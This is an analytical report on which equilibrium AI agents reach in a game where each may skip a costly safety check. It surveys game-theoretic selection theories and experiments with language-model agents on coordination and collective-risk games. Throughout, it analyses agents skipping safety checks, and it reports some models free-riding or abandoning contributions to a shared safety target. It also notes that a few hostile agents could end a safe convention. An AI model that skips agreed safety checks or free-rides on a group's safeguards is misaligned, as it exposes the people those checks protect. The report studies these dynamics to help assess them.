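The fourth question about the checking game is which equilibrium the agents will reach. Theories that address this question are called theories of *equilibrium selection*, and most of them predict both-skip. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them rely on the same fact, that an agent does better by checking only if it is more than two-thirds sure the other will check.

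### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used two criteria. Under the first, one equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if it gives every agent more. Both-check payoff-dominates both-skip, since each agent gets 4 instead of 2. The case for expecting both-check is that both agents can read the table and both do best in the same cell, so they have no conflict to settle.

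The case against is that neither agent can be sure what the other will do, and talking may not help. An agent that plans to skip gets 3 if the other checks but only 2 if the other skips, so it gains by promising to check even though it won't. The promise therefore gives the other agent little reason to trust it. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990 about a game of the same form.

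*Risk dominance* takes this doubt into account by comparing what the agents lose if they leave each equilibrium alone. The usual test, found for example in MIT lecture notes on global games, multiplies the two agents' losses:

- both-check: (4 − 3) × (4 − 3) = 1
- both-skip: (2 − 0) × (2 − 0) = 4

The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant, which here is both-skip. In a symmetric game with two actions, this test is equivalent to finding an agent's best action when the other agent is equally likely to take either one. Checking then yields 2 on average and skipping yields 2.5.

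Adding 100 to every payoff changes the price of anarchy but not risk dominance, which depends only on the differences between payoffs. But a small change in the cost of a check can change which equilibrium is risk-dominant. In the earlier version of the game with rare disasters, where a check costs 0.1, an agent loses 0.1 by leaving either equilibrium, so neither is risk-dominant. If a check cost 0.09, both-check would be risk-dominant, and if it cost 0.11, both-skip would be. An assessor will rarely know another company's costs that precisely.

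When the two criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, so their 1988 theory selects both-check. Harsanyi later dropped this priority and relied on risk dominance, which selects both-skip. The two theories therefore lead to opposite safety verdicts on the same table.

### The tracing procedure

Harsanyi and Selten also needed a method for games where such simple comparisons don't settle the matter. They used the *tracing procedure*, which Harsanyi had proposed in 1975. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, describe it as a gradual change from an easy game to the real one. In the easy game G₀, each player simply responds to a prior belief about what the others will do. The players then move through a series of games

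Gₜ = (1 − t) · G₀ + t · G,

where G is the real game and t goes from 0 to 1. As t rises, the prior belief counts for less and the others' actual strategies count for more. In almost all games, following the equilibrium along this path leads to a single equilibrium of G.

In the checking game, if A believes that B will check with probability q, checking beats skipping by 4q − (2 + q) = 3q − 2. Suppose A's prior for B is 0.9 and B's prior for A is 0.5. At t = 0, A checks, because 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, and B skips, because 3 × 0.5 − 2 = −0.5. As t rises, each agent gives more weight to what the other is actually doing:

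- A faces an agent that skips, so its gain from checking is 0.7(1 − t) − 2t, which reaches zero at t ≈ 0.26.
- B faces an agent that checks, so its gain from checking is −0.5(1 − t) + t, which would reach zero at t ≈ 0.33.

A gives up first. Both agents then skip, and nothing changes for the rest of the path.

The result depends on the priors, which Harsanyi and Selten chose by a rule when comparing two equilibria. Each agent treats the other's confidence that its partner will check as equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The other agent would check only if this confidence were above 2/3, so the prior probability that it checks is 1/3. Because 1/3 is below 2/3, both agents skip at the start and keep skipping.

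The equilibrium that the procedure selects is hard to compute in large games. Goldberg and colleagues prove that finding it is PSPACE-complete, even with two players and priors of the kind Harsanyi and Selten prescribed. Their proof relates the procedure to following a line through an enormous graph, in which each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and a small program computes any node's neighbours. It is easy to check that a node is the end of some line, but checking that it is the end of the line from a particular starting node may require following the whole line, which can be exponentially long. Similarly, it is easy to check that a profile is an equilibrium but hard to check that it is the one the procedure selects. The path can also double back exponentially many times, with t falling as well as rising.

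This weakens the tracing procedure as a prediction, because agents are unlikely to find an equilibrium that no practical computer could. However, the theorem concerns the hardest games. The checking game takes a few lines, and an analyst with a small model of two commercial agents may never meet a hard case. The result also doesn't affect methods that predict behaviour without tracing such a path, including those below.

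### Slight uncertainty about the payoffs

The tracing procedure has to assume prior beliefs. In a *global game*, beliefs about the other player instead come from uncertainty about the payoffs. The payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a small error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) proved that in games with two players and two actions, the players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the error shrinks to zero.

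Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, make this argument for two investors, and the same steps work for the checking game. Suppose checking is worth x more to each agent than in the original table, whatever the other agent does, so that the original game has x = 0. Each agent has its own estimate of x, which is as likely to be too high as too low, and neither has any other information about x. Checking beats skipping by 1 + x if the other agent checks and by x − 2 if the other agent skips.

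1. An agent whose estimate is below −1 skips, because it expects to lose by checking even if the other agent is certain to check.
2. Consider an agent whose estimate is exactly −1. The other agent's estimate is below −1 with probability 1/2, so the other agent skips with probability at least 1/2. The expected gain from checking is then at most ½(1 + x) + ½(x − 2) = x − ½, which is −1.5. This agent skips too, and so do agents with slightly higher estimates.
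3. Agents now skip over a wider range of estimates, and step 2 applies again at the new upper end. The range keeps growing until x − ½ is zero at its edge, which happens at x = ½.
4. The same reasoning works downwards from x = 2, above which an agent always checks. It also stops at ½.

So each agent checks if its estimate is above ½ and skips if it is below. When x is really 0 and the errors are tiny, both estimates are close to 0, so both agents skip, even though each is almost certain that both would do better by checking. Both skip because of the remote possibility that x is low enough to make skipping the best choice whatever the other agent does. Neither agent has to believe that x is this low. It is enough that each is unsure what the other believes, what the other thinks it believes, and so on.

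Agents do not have to reason through all these steps to behave this way. Morris and Shin show that in a large group, an agent follows the same rule if it treats every possible share of other agents checking as equally likely and chooses its best reply. The expected share is then 1/2, which is below 2/3, so the agent skips.

The argument depends on the agents' errors being separate. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) lists among recent criticisms that public information, such as a market price, can serve as a coordination device and bring back multiple equilibria. Two commercial agents that read the same published rulebook or shared log have such public information. If both see the exact value of x, and each knows that the other does, both-check is an equilibrium again whenever x is above −1.

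Larger games are also less predictable. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2003) extends the theorem to any number of players and actions, provided that a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. A single profile still survives as the errors vanish, but which one may depend on the exact distribution of the errors. The paper gives conditions on the payoffs under which the distribution does not matter. Outside those conditions, an assessor would need to know how the agents' errors are distributed as well as how large they are.

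### Counting the mistakes

Other theories drop the assumption of careful reasoning and study populations whose members adapt and occasionally make mistakes. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a finite population in which successful strategies spread while random "mutations" change some players' strategies. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) presents a related model in which players are drawn at random from a large population each period. Each player responds to a sample of past play and sometimes experiments or makes a mistake. An equilibrium is *stochastically stable* if the share of time the population spends there in the long run stays above zero as the rate of mistakes approaches zero.

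Suppose 11 agents play the checking game, each dealing with all 10 others in every round. Each agent chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous round, except that with a small probability ε it does the opposite. If everyone is checking, an agent keeps checking as long as at most three of the other ten skip. If four agents skip by mistake in the same round, the seven that checked all switch to skipping. The four that skipped saw only three other skippers, so they return to checking, but they now face seven skippers and skip again in the following round. Four simultaneous mistakes are therefore enough to move the population from both-check to both-skip.

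Moving from both-skip back to both-check takes eight simultaneous mistakes. If ε is 1%, four or more mistakes coincide about once in 320,000 rounds, and eight or more about once in 60 trillion, so the population will spend almost all its time skipping. A large population leaves both-check when about a third of its agents make mistakes at once, and leaves both-skip when about two-thirds do. Both events become rarer as ε falls, but leaving both-skip does so much faster, so the share of time spent there approaches 100%.

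In games with two players and two actions, the stochastically stable equilibria are essentially the risk-dominant ones. Young shows that stochastically stable and risk-dominant equilibria can differ in larger games, so an assessor modelling such a game cannot use the simple product test instead of counting mistakes.

### How long the long run is

These calculations give the share of time a population spends in each equilibrium over an unlimited period. A company deploying agents for three years may care more about where its agents start. With 101 agents instead of 11, leaving both-check takes 34 simultaneous mistakes. At a mistake rate of 1%, the expected wait for that is about 10⁴¹ rounds. A population that starts out checking would in practice keep checking forever, even though stochastic stability selects both-skip.

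Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, acknowledge that the wait can be extremely long when the population is large and the noise is tiny, but they note an exception for agents that interact in small, close-knit groups. Suppose the 101 agents form a ring and each deals only with its two neighbours. If one neighbour skips, only half of an agent's partners are checking, which is less than 2/3, so the agent skips too. Two adjacent skippers therefore keep each other skipping, and the agents on either side join them in the next round. Two adjacent mistakes are enough to end the safe pattern in a ring of any size.

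Kreindler and Young also show that selection can be quick without local groups if the noise is small but not extremely small. In the simple model above, quick selection takes a good deal of noise. At a mistake rate of 25%, the 101 agents leave both-check after about 30 rounds on average, but a quarter of them are already skipping by mistake in any given round. So how much stochastic stability matters in practice depends on which agents interact and how often they make mistakes, and an assessor could measure both.

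### Mistakes that depend on the situation

A more fundamental objection is that agents may not make mistakes at the same rate everywhere. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, give an example with two equilibria, one worth 8 to each player and the other worth 6. The second is risk-dominant and prevails in the long run if mistakes are equally common in all situations. But if players near the better equilibrium make mistakes at the rate εᵃ instead of ε, the better equilibrium prevails when a is above 3/2 and the population is large.

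The same calculation for the checking game compares two probabilities. In a population of N agents, leaving both-check takes about N/3 mistakes and leaving both-skip takes about 2N/3. Ignoring factors that matter less as ε falls, the probabilities are

(εᵃ)^(N/3) and ε^(2N/3).

They are equal when a = 2, so both-check prevails if a is above 2. If 11 agents make mistakes in 1% of their choices when skipping is the norm, checking prevails only if they make mistakes less than about once in 12,000 choices when checking is the norm.

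Bergin and Lipman prove the much more general result that, for any long-run outcome the population could have without mistakes, some set of small mistake rates will bring its long-run behaviour as close to that outcome as desired. These rates may vary from one situation to another, and the possible outcomes include any division of the population's time between the equilibria. Adding mistakes therefore narrows the prediction only if the theory also restricts how their rates vary.

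One reply is that only extreme variation in mistake rates would change the original prediction. If agents made mistakes ten times as often in one situation as in another, and this ratio stayed fixed as both rates fell, the prediction would still hold. Bergin and Lipman accept this, but they see no reason to assume a fixed ratio without a model of why mistakes happen.

The models they mention would favour different equilibria here. If "mistakes" are really experiments, agents have less reason to experiment when they are getting 4 than when they are getting 2, which favours both-check. If they are true errors, and agents make fewer errors when each would lose them more, this favours the unsafe equilibrium. An agent loses 1 by mistakenly skipping when the others check, but 2 by mistakenly checking when the others skip, so agents would err less often in the unsafe equilibrium. The payoff table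 doesn't show which model is right. For software agents, an assessor may be able to find out from logs, by counting how often the agents depart from each equilibrium.

### Where learning starts

If the agents learn quickly and make few mistakes, their starting point decides where they end up. The *basin of attraction* of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. A standard model of learning is the *replicator dynamic*, in which an agent increases the probability of an action in proportion to how much better that action does than the agent's current average. If A checks with probability p and B with probability q, then

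dp/dt = p(1 − p)(3q − 2), and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(3p − 2).

When the members of a single population play one another, p and q are equal. The share that checks rises if it starts above 2/3 and falls if it starts below. If every starting share is equally likely, the population reaches both-check one time in three.

Two agents that learn separately do slightly worse. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games via Computing Regions of Attraction* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) computes the basins of attraction for a stag hunt in which players lose 1 by leaving the better equilibrium and 2 by leaving the other. The checking game has the same losses, so its learning paths are identical. In 1/9 of cases, both agents start with a probability of checking above 2/3 and learn to check. In 4/9, both start below 2/3 and learn to skip. In the remaining 4/9, one starts above and the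 other below, and the result depends on which crosses 2/3 first.

To settle these cases, Panageas and Piliouras use a quantity that stays constant as the agents learn. In the checking game it can be written as

p²(1 − p) / [q²(1 − q)].

At the mixed equilibrium, p and q are both 2/3 and the ratio is 1. Any path that ends there must therefore have had a ratio of 1 from the start. Apart from the diagonal p = q, the points with this ratio lie on the curve

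q = ½(1 − p + √(1 + 2p − 3p²)),

which separates the two basins. Starting points above the curve lead to both-check and those below it lead to both-skip. The area above is (18 − 2√3π)/27, or about 26.4% of the square, which leaves 73.6% for both-skip. The curve itself has no area, so the agents almost never end up in the mixed equilibrium.

This theory and the tracing procedure can predict different equilibria for the same pair of agents. Suppose one agent starts by checking with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5. At p = 0.9 the curve is at about 0.35, which is below 0.5, so the agents learn to check. But the tracing procedure led to both-skip when the agents' beliefs about each other were 0.9 and 0.5. An assessor therefore has to decide whether the agents reach an equilibrium by reasoning or by learning.

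### An average price of anarchy

Panageas and Piliouras use the basins to define an *average price of anarchy*. They weight the welfare in each equilibrium by the size of its basin and compare the average with the optimum. They divide the optimum by the average, but the figures here are the other way up, to match the ratios given earlier. For the checking game with two separate learners and uniformly random starts, the average total payoff is

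0.264 × 8 + 0.736 × 4 ≈ 5.05,

or 63% of the optimum of 8. This lies between the price of anarchy, 50%, and the price of stability, 100%, as it always must when the agents converge to equilibria.

The average can be much better than the worst case. In the earlier game with two agents and two identical links, picking a link at random was an equilibrium with a ratio of 3/2. Panageas and Piliouras prove that with equal numbers of agents and links, almost every starting point leads to an equilibrium with a ratio of 1. They also study a game in which two players each get 1 if both choose the first action, w if both choose the second, and 0 if their choices differ. As w grows, the worst equilibrium's share of the optimum approaches zero, but the average never falls below about 83% of the optimum.

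When w is 2, that game has exactly the same learning paths as the checking game. But its larger basin leads to the better equilibrium, so its average is 87% of the optimum, compared with 63% for the checking game.

These averages depend heavily on the distribution of starting points. Panageas and Piliouras chose a uniform distribution to represent complete ignorance about the agents' initial beliefs, but they note that the method works with any distribution. For example, the agents' starting probabilities of checking might be spread evenly between 1/2 and 1 if training had already made them more likely than not to check.

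| Who learns | Starting probability of checking | Reach both-check | Average share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One population | 0 to 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Two separate agents | 0 to 1 | 26% | 63% |
| One population | 1/2 to 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Two separate agents | 1/2 to 1 | 79% | 89% |

The safe equilibrium goes from unlikely to likely even though the payoffs don't change. For a safety assessment, the third column is more useful than the fourth, because the average price of anarchy combines the probability of the unsafe pattern with how much the agents lose under it. Both numbers are of little use without some evidence about how the agents behave when they first meet.

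### Learning that never settles

All of these theories assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, but with some ways of learning they never do. Suppose A checks and B skips, and each then switches to the best reply to the other's last move. Now A skips and B checks. If both keep switching at the same time, they swap roles forever and never check together. This cycle is easy to break, because the agents reach an equilibrium as soon as one moves while the other waits.

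Other cycles are harder to break. In the earlier invoice game, A learns to inspect the invoice where B has been hiding the charge, so B starts hiding it in the other invoice, and A follows. Under the replicator dynamic, their probabilities circle the mixed equilibrium without getting closer to it.

A learning rule is *uncoupled* if each player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs, which is the natural case for agents from different developers. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) showed that no smooth, deterministic rule of this kind leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if only games with a single equilibrium are considered. *An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) dropped the restriction to uncoupled rules and proved that in some games no deterministic learning dynamic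 leads to Nash equilibria from every starting point. Those games are unusual, and the proof relies on a feature that slight changes to their payoffs would remove. For approximate equilibria, however, a similar impossibility holds for enough games that randomly drawn payoffs could produce such a game.

These theorems prove only that no rule works in every game, so learning may still succeed in a particular game of interest. In the checking game, the replicator dynamic converges from every starting point. The theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell also doesn't apply to some rules that include random search. And an assessor can use a looser kind of equilibrium, since no-regret learning leads to the set of coarse correlated equilibria in every game. Still, if a model of the agents includes a contest like the one over invoices, the assessor should check for cycles before relying on an equilibrium forecast.

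Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) caution in *Be Careful Who You Trust* that these theories do not establish that language models learn or reason in any of these ways.

### Discarding only the implausible equilibria

An assessor who doubts these forecasts can still treat some equilibria as more relevant than others. *Empirical equilibrium* (Velez and Brown, 2018) builds on experiments in which people often fail to choose the best action but tend to choose better actions more often than worse ones. Behaviour is *payoff-monotone* if, given what the others are doing, each player is at least as likely to take one action as another exactly when its expected payoff is at least as high. An *empirical equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium that payoff-monotone behaviour can approach as closely as desired. Every finite game has at least one.

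Suppose two agents each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to sign a document. Each earns 1 if both sign and nothing otherwise. It is a Nash equilibrium for neither to sign, because an agent that signs alone still earns nothing. But signing is never worse than not signing, and it is better if there is any chance that the other agent signs. Under payoff-monotone behaviour, each agent therefore signs with probability at least 1/2. This rules out the equilibrium in which neither signs, because the agents' behaviour cannot come close to it.

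All three equilibria of the checking game survive. Velez and Brown show that an equilibrium always survives if each player's strategy is the only best reply to the others' strategies, which is true of both-check and both-skip. The mixed equilibrium survives because, if both agents check with a probability just above 2/3, checking has the higher payoff and is the more common choice, so their behaviour is payoff-monotone. The game therefore still has an unsafe equilibrium, and the assessor can no longer dismiss it as a mathematical curiosity.

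The concept has more effect in one of Velez and Brown's own examples. Two partners want to dissolve a business that is worth 60 to one and 100 to the other. Both bid, and the higher bidder takes the business and pays the other. In the first auction the payment is the winner's bid, and in the second it is the loser's. Leaving aside tiny inefficiencies, the Nash equilibria of both auctions allow any payment from 30 to 50, so a designer who examined all of them would consider the auctions equivalent. In the empirical equilibria, the payment is roughly 30 to 34 in the first auction, which favours the partner who values the business more, and 46 to 50 in the second, which favours the other partner. These results require a bidding limit well above 100.

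This standard requires much less of the assessor than a theory that selects a single equilibrium does. It does not depend on priors, a starting distribution or the exact form of the mistakes, and the assessor can test payoff-monotonicity against records of what agents did. It is also more cautious than some older refinements, which discard any equilibrium where a player uses an action that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Velez and Brown cite many experiments in which people persistently choose such actions. But they do not expect every surviving equilibrium to matter in practice, because in some games with several strict equilibria, people consistently settle on particular ones.

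## How language model agents settle coordination games

Most theories of equilibrium selection predict that both agents in the checking game will skip. In experiments, language model agents often do better, at least when both run on the same model. But their choices also depend on factors outside the payoff table, such as the wording of the prompt, the model version and the partner. No one can yet confidently predict which equilibrium a new pair of agents will reach.

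### A stag hunt with the checking game's payoffs

Affonso's comparison of 25 models includes the closest test of the checking game, a ten-round stag hunt. The prompt described the payoffs in words, stated the number of rounds, gave the full history and used neutral letters for the two options. The models also played a riskier version, in which the risky option has the higher expected payoff only if an agent is at least 75% sure that its partner will choose it too, instead of 67%.

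Affonso's main measure of coordination is the share of rounds in which both players made the same choice. Over six coordination games, the models' rates ranged from 62% to 85%. But a pair that skipped in every round would score 100%, and one of the six games is matching pennies, where two good players match only half the time. The rates therefore don't show how often each provider's models made the risky choice in the stag hunt, which is what a safety assessor would want to know. An assessor could work this out from the full dataset, which Affonso has published.

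The paper does give each model's cooperation rate over ten other games, mostly prisoner's dilemmas and games about contributing to a shared pool.

| Provider | Models tested | Cooperation rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 39.3% to 71.5% |
| Google | 6 | 8.3% to 56.8% |
| OpenAI | 8 | 1.5% to 53.7% |
| Alibaba | 1 | 49.4% |
| Mistral | 1 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 31.0% to 36.6% |
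| Meta | 1 | 19.9% |

The differences are large, but they don't reliably predict how models would play the checking game, because defecting is always the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated only 1.5% of the time, might still check every time in the checking game if it expected its partner to check.

Affonso paired models from different providers, but only 16 of the 25, and most of those were cheaper models. Each of the 16 played itself and every other one five times per game. The nine frontier models played only scripted opponents, such as one that always picks the same option, once each per game. In the paired games, most models cooperated with other models about as much as with copies of themselves, or less. A company that tests its agent only against copies will therefore tend to overestimate how much cooperation it will see.

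### When the better equilibrium is the riskier one

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested a two-agent game in which each agent can protect the other by looking something up. Each agent must choose an option for its own case, but the option that looks best is unsafe, and only the other agent can discover this. An agent that looks it up takes a deduction from its reward and gives up 0.35 it could have earned from its own work. It can then post a warning. At the end, each agent gets 0.15 if its own choice is right and another 0.50 if both agents' choices are right. The payoffs below assume that the look-up deduction is 0.10 and that the agents pass on and use the warnings correctly.

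| | B looks up | B works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A looks up** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **A works alone** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt, and a much riskier one than the checking game. Looking up is an agent's better choice only if it is at least 90% sure that the other will too. If the cost is k, the required probability is 0.7 + 2k, so working alone is always better when the cost is above 0.15. The pair still gains from looking up as long as the cost is below 0.30.

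Malenfant ran 45 episodes per model at each lookup cost, with the same model in both roles. At a cost of 0.15, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the fact in 98.9% of its decisions, while Anthropic's Fable 5 did so in 5.6%. At a cost of 0.30, the rates were 70% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for Muse Spark 1.1. When looking up was free, Opus always did it and Fable did it 55.6% of the time, so the provider alone would not have been enough to predict the result.

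Risk dominance fits Fable's play reasonably well, but not that of GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus. These two also kept looking up at costs where they could have earned more by working alone. They behaved roughly as if maximising the pair's total earnings, which is encouraging when one company owns both agents. Agents that work for rival companies may not share that goal, and the experiment did not pair different models.

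Malenfant's other main experiment replaced the partner with a script that always did its part. The prompt gave the agent a share of the team's reward, and Malenfant varied this share and the cost over 3,015 decisions per model. GPT-5.6 Sol now switched between looking up and working alone almost exactly where its own payoff favoured the switch. Fable looked up in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its visible reasoning, Fable sometimes accepted the loss to protect the other agent. An assessor who had seen only this experiment would have been badly wrong to expect Fable to look things up in the two-agent game too.

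Liu and colleagues studied a stag hunt for groups of two, three or five agents. An agent that hunts the stag gets 4 if enough others do too and 0 otherwise, while one that hunts the hare always gets 2. The agents choose one after another and see the earlier choices. The researchers tested seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, but each group contained copies of only one model. Without telling the other agents, the researchers had a program reverse some agents' choices, so that "stag" became "hare" in both the public record and the result.

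In groups of five where three hunters were enough, the results were as follows.

| Agents with reversed choices | Success, counting original choices | Success, counting reversed choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the fall to 12% comes directly from the program reversing the agents' choices. If all five agents choose the stag and the program reverses four of those choices, only one hunter is left. The models remained surprisingly willing to hunt the stag after seeing misleading reports. The gap between 78% and 12% is a reason for assessors to record what happened as well as what the agents chose.

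The study is weaker evidence that models resist a risk-dominant equilibrium. With these payoffs, an agent in a group of five should hunt the stag if it thinks each of the others has at least about a 39% chance of doing so. In the two-player version the threshold is 50%, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. In the checking game it is 67%. The study also ran no condition without reversed choices for groups of three and five, so it cannot show how much of the decline in the agents' original choices came from the misleading reports.

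### Agreeing without talking

In other coordination games, several equilibria are equally good and the agents only need to pick the same one. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often do this by choosing a *focal point*, an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. Two people who win a prize only if they name the same number from 1 to 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100.

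In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in different orders. The researchers measured the probability that two randomly chosen participants would give the same answer, then multiplied it by the number of options, so that random choice scores 1.

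When told simply to pick an answer, the seven models in the main analysis agreed with one another more than people did. When told to coordinate, they roughly matched the people in Amsterdam but did clearly worse than those in Nottingham, where the best answers depended more on culture. More reasoning did not help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option on the list, which does not help two agents coordinate if they see the list in different orders. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised the models' scores to the human level or above, while asking for the most salient option had little effect. Models from the same family agreed more often than models from different families.

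The researchers also tested a game with some conflict of interest, in which two players divide disks of different values and are both penalized for each disk they disagree about. Against students' recorded choices, gpt-oss-120b did about as well as a simple rule that gives each disk to the nearer player. None of these games has a safe but worse equilibrium like the one where both agents skip checking, so the results show how well models avoid a mismatch but not whether models would take the risk of checking.

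An agent that knows its partner is a copy should find coordination easier. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of one model played one-round games without communicating, each knowing that the others were copies. In most kinds of two-player game, they scored above the Nash baseline. The open-weight models scored below it in the battle of the sexes and in games where they had to choose different actions. Coordination was much less reliable in teams, and larger models were not consistently better.

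Agents from different companies lack this advantage, and *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly they can coordinate without it. In its simplest game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair scores 10 if Bob is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, but this lowers the score by 5. She can instead signal by turning a light on or leaving it off, which doesn't lower the score, but she and Bob have never agreed what the light means.

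Signalling with the light is worthwhile only if Bob is at least 75% likely to read it correctly. Without a shared convention the chance is 50%, so signalling averages 0 if he guesses, while removing the wall guarantees 5. Yet many leading models used the light, and pairs of different models averaged well below 5 over ten episodes each. In one failed episode, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that the choice of code was arbitrary, then decided that "on" usually means cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally means dog. Gemini does well with copies of itself because it always uses the same code, so testing it only against copies would have missed the problem.

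When the researchers asked models to write a program for both roles in advance, many programs used alphabetical order. This rule fails if another program treats "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, or if the other agent reads the task in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

In another of their games, the agents had to pull the same lever, and they could agree on the one with the highest reward, 1.01, or on one marked with a big red arrow. Payoff dominance selects the lever with the highest reward, and no theory based only on payoffs takes the arrow into account. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Only Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the highest reward across the games of this kind.

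Some evidence suggests that mixed groups can do better. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), models played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Groups of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and groups of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Groups with one Grok 3 Mini and up to four copies of o4-mini scored between those averages. This evidence covers a single combination of models, and the paper calls it preliminary. Hayler and colleagues found that most failures in their small version of Hanabi came from players who assumed different conventions.

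One remedy tested was a short written rule in the prompts, telling agents to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. With this rule, agents in the cat and dog game consistently removed the wall. The rule reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2, but it made agents too cautious in games where they could have worked out a convention as they played. Developers would have to agree on the rule beforehand, though this is easier than agreeing on every convention their agents might need.

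### Conventions in populations of models

Groups of agents can also develop conventions through repeated interaction. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24 copies of the same model. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters as a name, and both gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they differed. Agents remembered only their last five meetings, and the prompt did not mention a wider population. The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

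Every population came to use a single name, including populations of up to 200 agents. Populations of every model except Llama 2, the oldest, did so within about 15 rounds. Each model's populations settled on some names more often than others, even though agreeing on any name earns the same payoff and no equilibrium is payoff-dominant or risk-dominant.

Some of this bias appeared only when agents interacted, so testing one agent without any history would not have revealed it. When agents had only two names to choose from, they showed no preference in their first meeting but favoured one by their third. In one test, agents chose the letter M 85% of the time after a particular pair of failed meetings, but chose Q only 45% of the time after the same history with the letters swapped.

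The researchers then let a population settle on a name and added a few agents that always used the other one. Once this *committed minority* was large enough, everyone else switched. In a comparable experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25% of the group. For language models, it depended on the model and the name, and the favoured name was harder to displace. In some populations of Llama 3.1 it was effectively zero, because the agents abandoned the weaker name without any committed minority. If a safe convention were the weaker one, a few faulty or hostile agents might be enough to end it, or it might end without any.

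Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised a well-known experiment from their training data and reproduced its result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that every model they questioned took the task to be a game between two players. The best strategy for two players is to keep the first name that works, but if everyone in a population did this, different pairs would stay stuck on different names. This reply is persuasive, and memory of published results would not easily explain why Llama 3.1 abandoned a settled convention. However, the models are now old, and no population mixed different models. The experiment also provides little evidence about conventions that are safer but riskier for an agent to follow, because all the names had the same payoff.

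### Reaching a shared target

In a *collective-risk game*, a group must raise enough money to prevent a disaster. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. Each player could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the total fell short of 120 units, everyone lost their remaining money with probability p.

Like the checking game, this game has a bad equilibrium, in which nobody contributes. If p is at least 1/2, there are also equilibria in which the group raises exactly 120, for example with 20 from each player. In these, the group fails if even one player gives 2 less.

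The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models, ten for each combination of conditions. When all six players were copies of one model, most models gave about 20 per player, whatever the risk. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people succeeded half the time at a risk of 0.9 and never at 0.1.

| Model | Games reaching the target | Average contribution at zero risk | The same, when told that only its own payoff matters |
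|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 18.0 | 4.8 |

At zero risk there is nothing to prevent, so contributing only loses money. Four of the five models still contributed, which suggests they gave a fair share by default, largely regardless of the stakes. Three of the models could usually give the right answer about whether contributing paid off at a given risk, but they contributed almost the same amount either way.

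A group of agents can behave predictably until one member is replaced. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six players, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed for nine rounds and then stopped, and the Gemini agents had contributed nothing extra to cover the shortfall. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents tended to contribute slightly more than their share, so their groups could still reach the target with Qwen as a member.

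Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs from the games to calculate which models would spread if agents copied whoever earned more. In a population of six agents who all play together, Qwen does best because it contributes less than the others in its group and so keeps more. At a risk of 0.9, the calculated success rate is 47%, compared with 76% if each of the five models were equally common. Companies could therefore make the whole group less safe if they compared their agents only with immediate rivals and switched to whichever model earned most.

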